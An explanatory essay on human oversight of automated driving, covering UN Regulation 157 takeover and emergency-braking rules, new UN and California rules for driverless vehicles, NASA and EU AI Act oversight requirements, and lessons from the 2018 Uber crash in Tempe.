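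When the system reaches its limits, it must signal the driver to take over, switch off any film on the car's screens, and strengthen the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car makes a "minimum risk manoeuvre", a controlled stop with its hazard lights on. The car must wait at least 10 seconds before starting it, unless there is a severe failure, and should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking to a stop at that rate.

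The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and deliberate head movements. It can take up to 30 seconds to detect that the driver is unavailable and another 15 seconds before it prompts the driver to take over. A driver who fell asleep at 130 km/h could therefore travel more than 2 km before the car stopped. The rule allows this because the car must keep driving safely in the meantime.

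In an emergency, defined as a situation where braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision, the regulation requires the car to brake hard or swerve by itself. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs exactly 90 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s², so the stalled lorry in the earlier example counts as an emergency as soon as it comes into view.

The regulation also specifies when the car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it. If the car is closing at speed $v$, it has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

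$$\frac{v}{2\times 6\text{ m/s}^2}+0.35\text{ s}$$

The other vehicle must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The time threshold allows for braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, plus about a third of a second for the car to respond. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the total is 1.18 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in experiments.

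Drivers can normally override the system by steering or by braking harder than it does. But during an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed. It may also reduce or ignore driver input that would cause a collision.

### Rules for cars without a driver

In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved rules for systems that do all the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on audits, monitoring in service and a "safety case", the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe.

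UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the vehicle-approval regulation, so it is not yet in force. The forum also produced a parallel version under a separate agreement that includes the United States. Under that agreement, each country decides whether to adopt all or part of the parallel version, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The role of remote staff remains unclear. According to a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination.

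The rules California adopted in April 2026 place many duties on the company. Police can cite it for its cars' moving violations, and it must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Officials can also order it to keep its fleet out of an emergency area. According to CDLLife, companies must give emergency crews access to a manual override, and the state can limit a fleet's size and speed, as well as where and in what weather it operates. The freeway ban on Waymo is one such restriction.

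A thirty-second response is fast enough to move a robotaxi that is blocking a fire engine. But a car at 30 m/s travels 900 m in that time, so the software has to handle anything sudden.

Companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to offer a service. The minimum for each phase is 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Such distances can reveal common faults but provide almost no evidence about serious crashes. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about one serious crash per 4.7 million miles, so a company whose cars had them ten times as often would still probably complete 50,000 miles without one.

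### Spacecraft and the EU's AI Act

NASA's human-rating requirements, which set standards for spacecraft that carry its crews, give the person more authority. The crew must be able to control the spacecraft's path and orientation manually, and to override the automation unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. The crew may fly through a computer, as Armstrong did over the Moon, but choosing from options offered by the automatic guidance does not count as manual control. NASA makes an exception for the climb through Earth's atmosphere when the spacecraft's structural and heat margins are too thin for manual control to be useful.

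Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject its output and stop it safely. These measures depend on the system's risks and autonomy, so the Act does not require a person to approve every action.

These requirements do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for specified uses, including some in critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products covered by the safety laws in section A of the Act's Annex I.

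Neither date brings Article 14 directly into force for the software that drives a car. The Act lists vehicle-approval laws in section B of the annex and leaves vehicles to those laws. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so Article 14 can still influence cars indirectly. It could apply directly to some systems that manage road traffic. The EU's current rules for automated cars refer to UN Regulation 157 and do not require fully automated vehicles to monitor whether a driver is available.

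### Reasons for keeping a person

The most practical reason to leave some control with people is that they can understand situations that designers left out of the model. UN Regulation 157 relies on this ability when it lists roadworks, bad weather and a load falling from a lorry as events that may require the driver to take over. But a car can reach a fallen mattress within ten seconds, and a driver who was watching a film will not have seen it come loose. A person is much more useful when the car can wait, for example in front of a road that looks closed.

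Another reason is that someone has to decide how to weigh one person's risk against another's. A swerve may protect the people in the car by endangering a motorcyclist in the next lane. A driver with half a second to react is unlikely to weigh those risks, but designers and regulators have time to do so beforehand, and the public can debate the limits they set. Many people would still not want a machine to make that choice. UN Regulation 157 contains several judgements of this kind. A car may swerve across a lane marking only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking. In an ordinary lane change, the car should not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s², but the limit is 3.7 m/s² when it is trying to reach a safe stopping place.

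Keeping a human operator also gives the public someone to hold accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects to this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

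In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

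Vasquez deserved some of the blame, since an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time. But Uber chose the one-second delay, and the NTSB also criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and lacking measures against inattention. Punishing a safety driver doesn't correct the software. California's rule that police can cite the company seems better, because the company can change every car in its fleet.

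Public consent is another reason for human supervision, because people may accept an automated vehicle more readily if they believe someone is watching over it. If that person cannot act in time, the public has consented on the basis of a protection that does not exist. Permits, public hearings and published crash data are a more honest basis for consent, though people would then have to accept that nobody may be able to intervene.

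Human approval can be just as empty. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make faulty systems look legitimate. He studied government decisions, where people often have minutes or hours. A supervisor who has only seconds and the machine's own summary can do little except agree. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), an American aviation design standard, directs designers to give users an active and meaningful role at every level of automation. An approval button does not meet that standard if the person has no time or separate information to refuse.

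### When there is no time for a person

If a person cannot understand and respond in the time available, the machine should act without waiting, because waiting wastes time it could use. At Tempe, one second of hard braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed the car from roughly 19 m/s to 12 m/s and cut the impact energy by about 60%. It might also have given Herzberg time to get out of the way.

MCAS is the strongest argument against letting a machine act alone, because it acted on one faulty sensor and caused the danger it was meant to prevent. Auto GCAS is much easier to defend because it acts late and briefly, and the pilot can override it. A machine that makes a decision without a person therefore needs tighter limits on what it can do and a way to detect faulty sensors.

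Designers can also lengthen the time budget by making the vehicle slow down. A car travelling at 15 m/s instead of 30 needs only 16 m to stop. If a stalled lorry comes into view 90 m ahead, the driver has less than one second to begin braking at 30 m/s but nearly 5 seconds at 15 m/s, which is enough for most people in takeover experiments. UN Regulation 157 already requires cars to slow down in bad weather and limits their speed to what their sensors can support.
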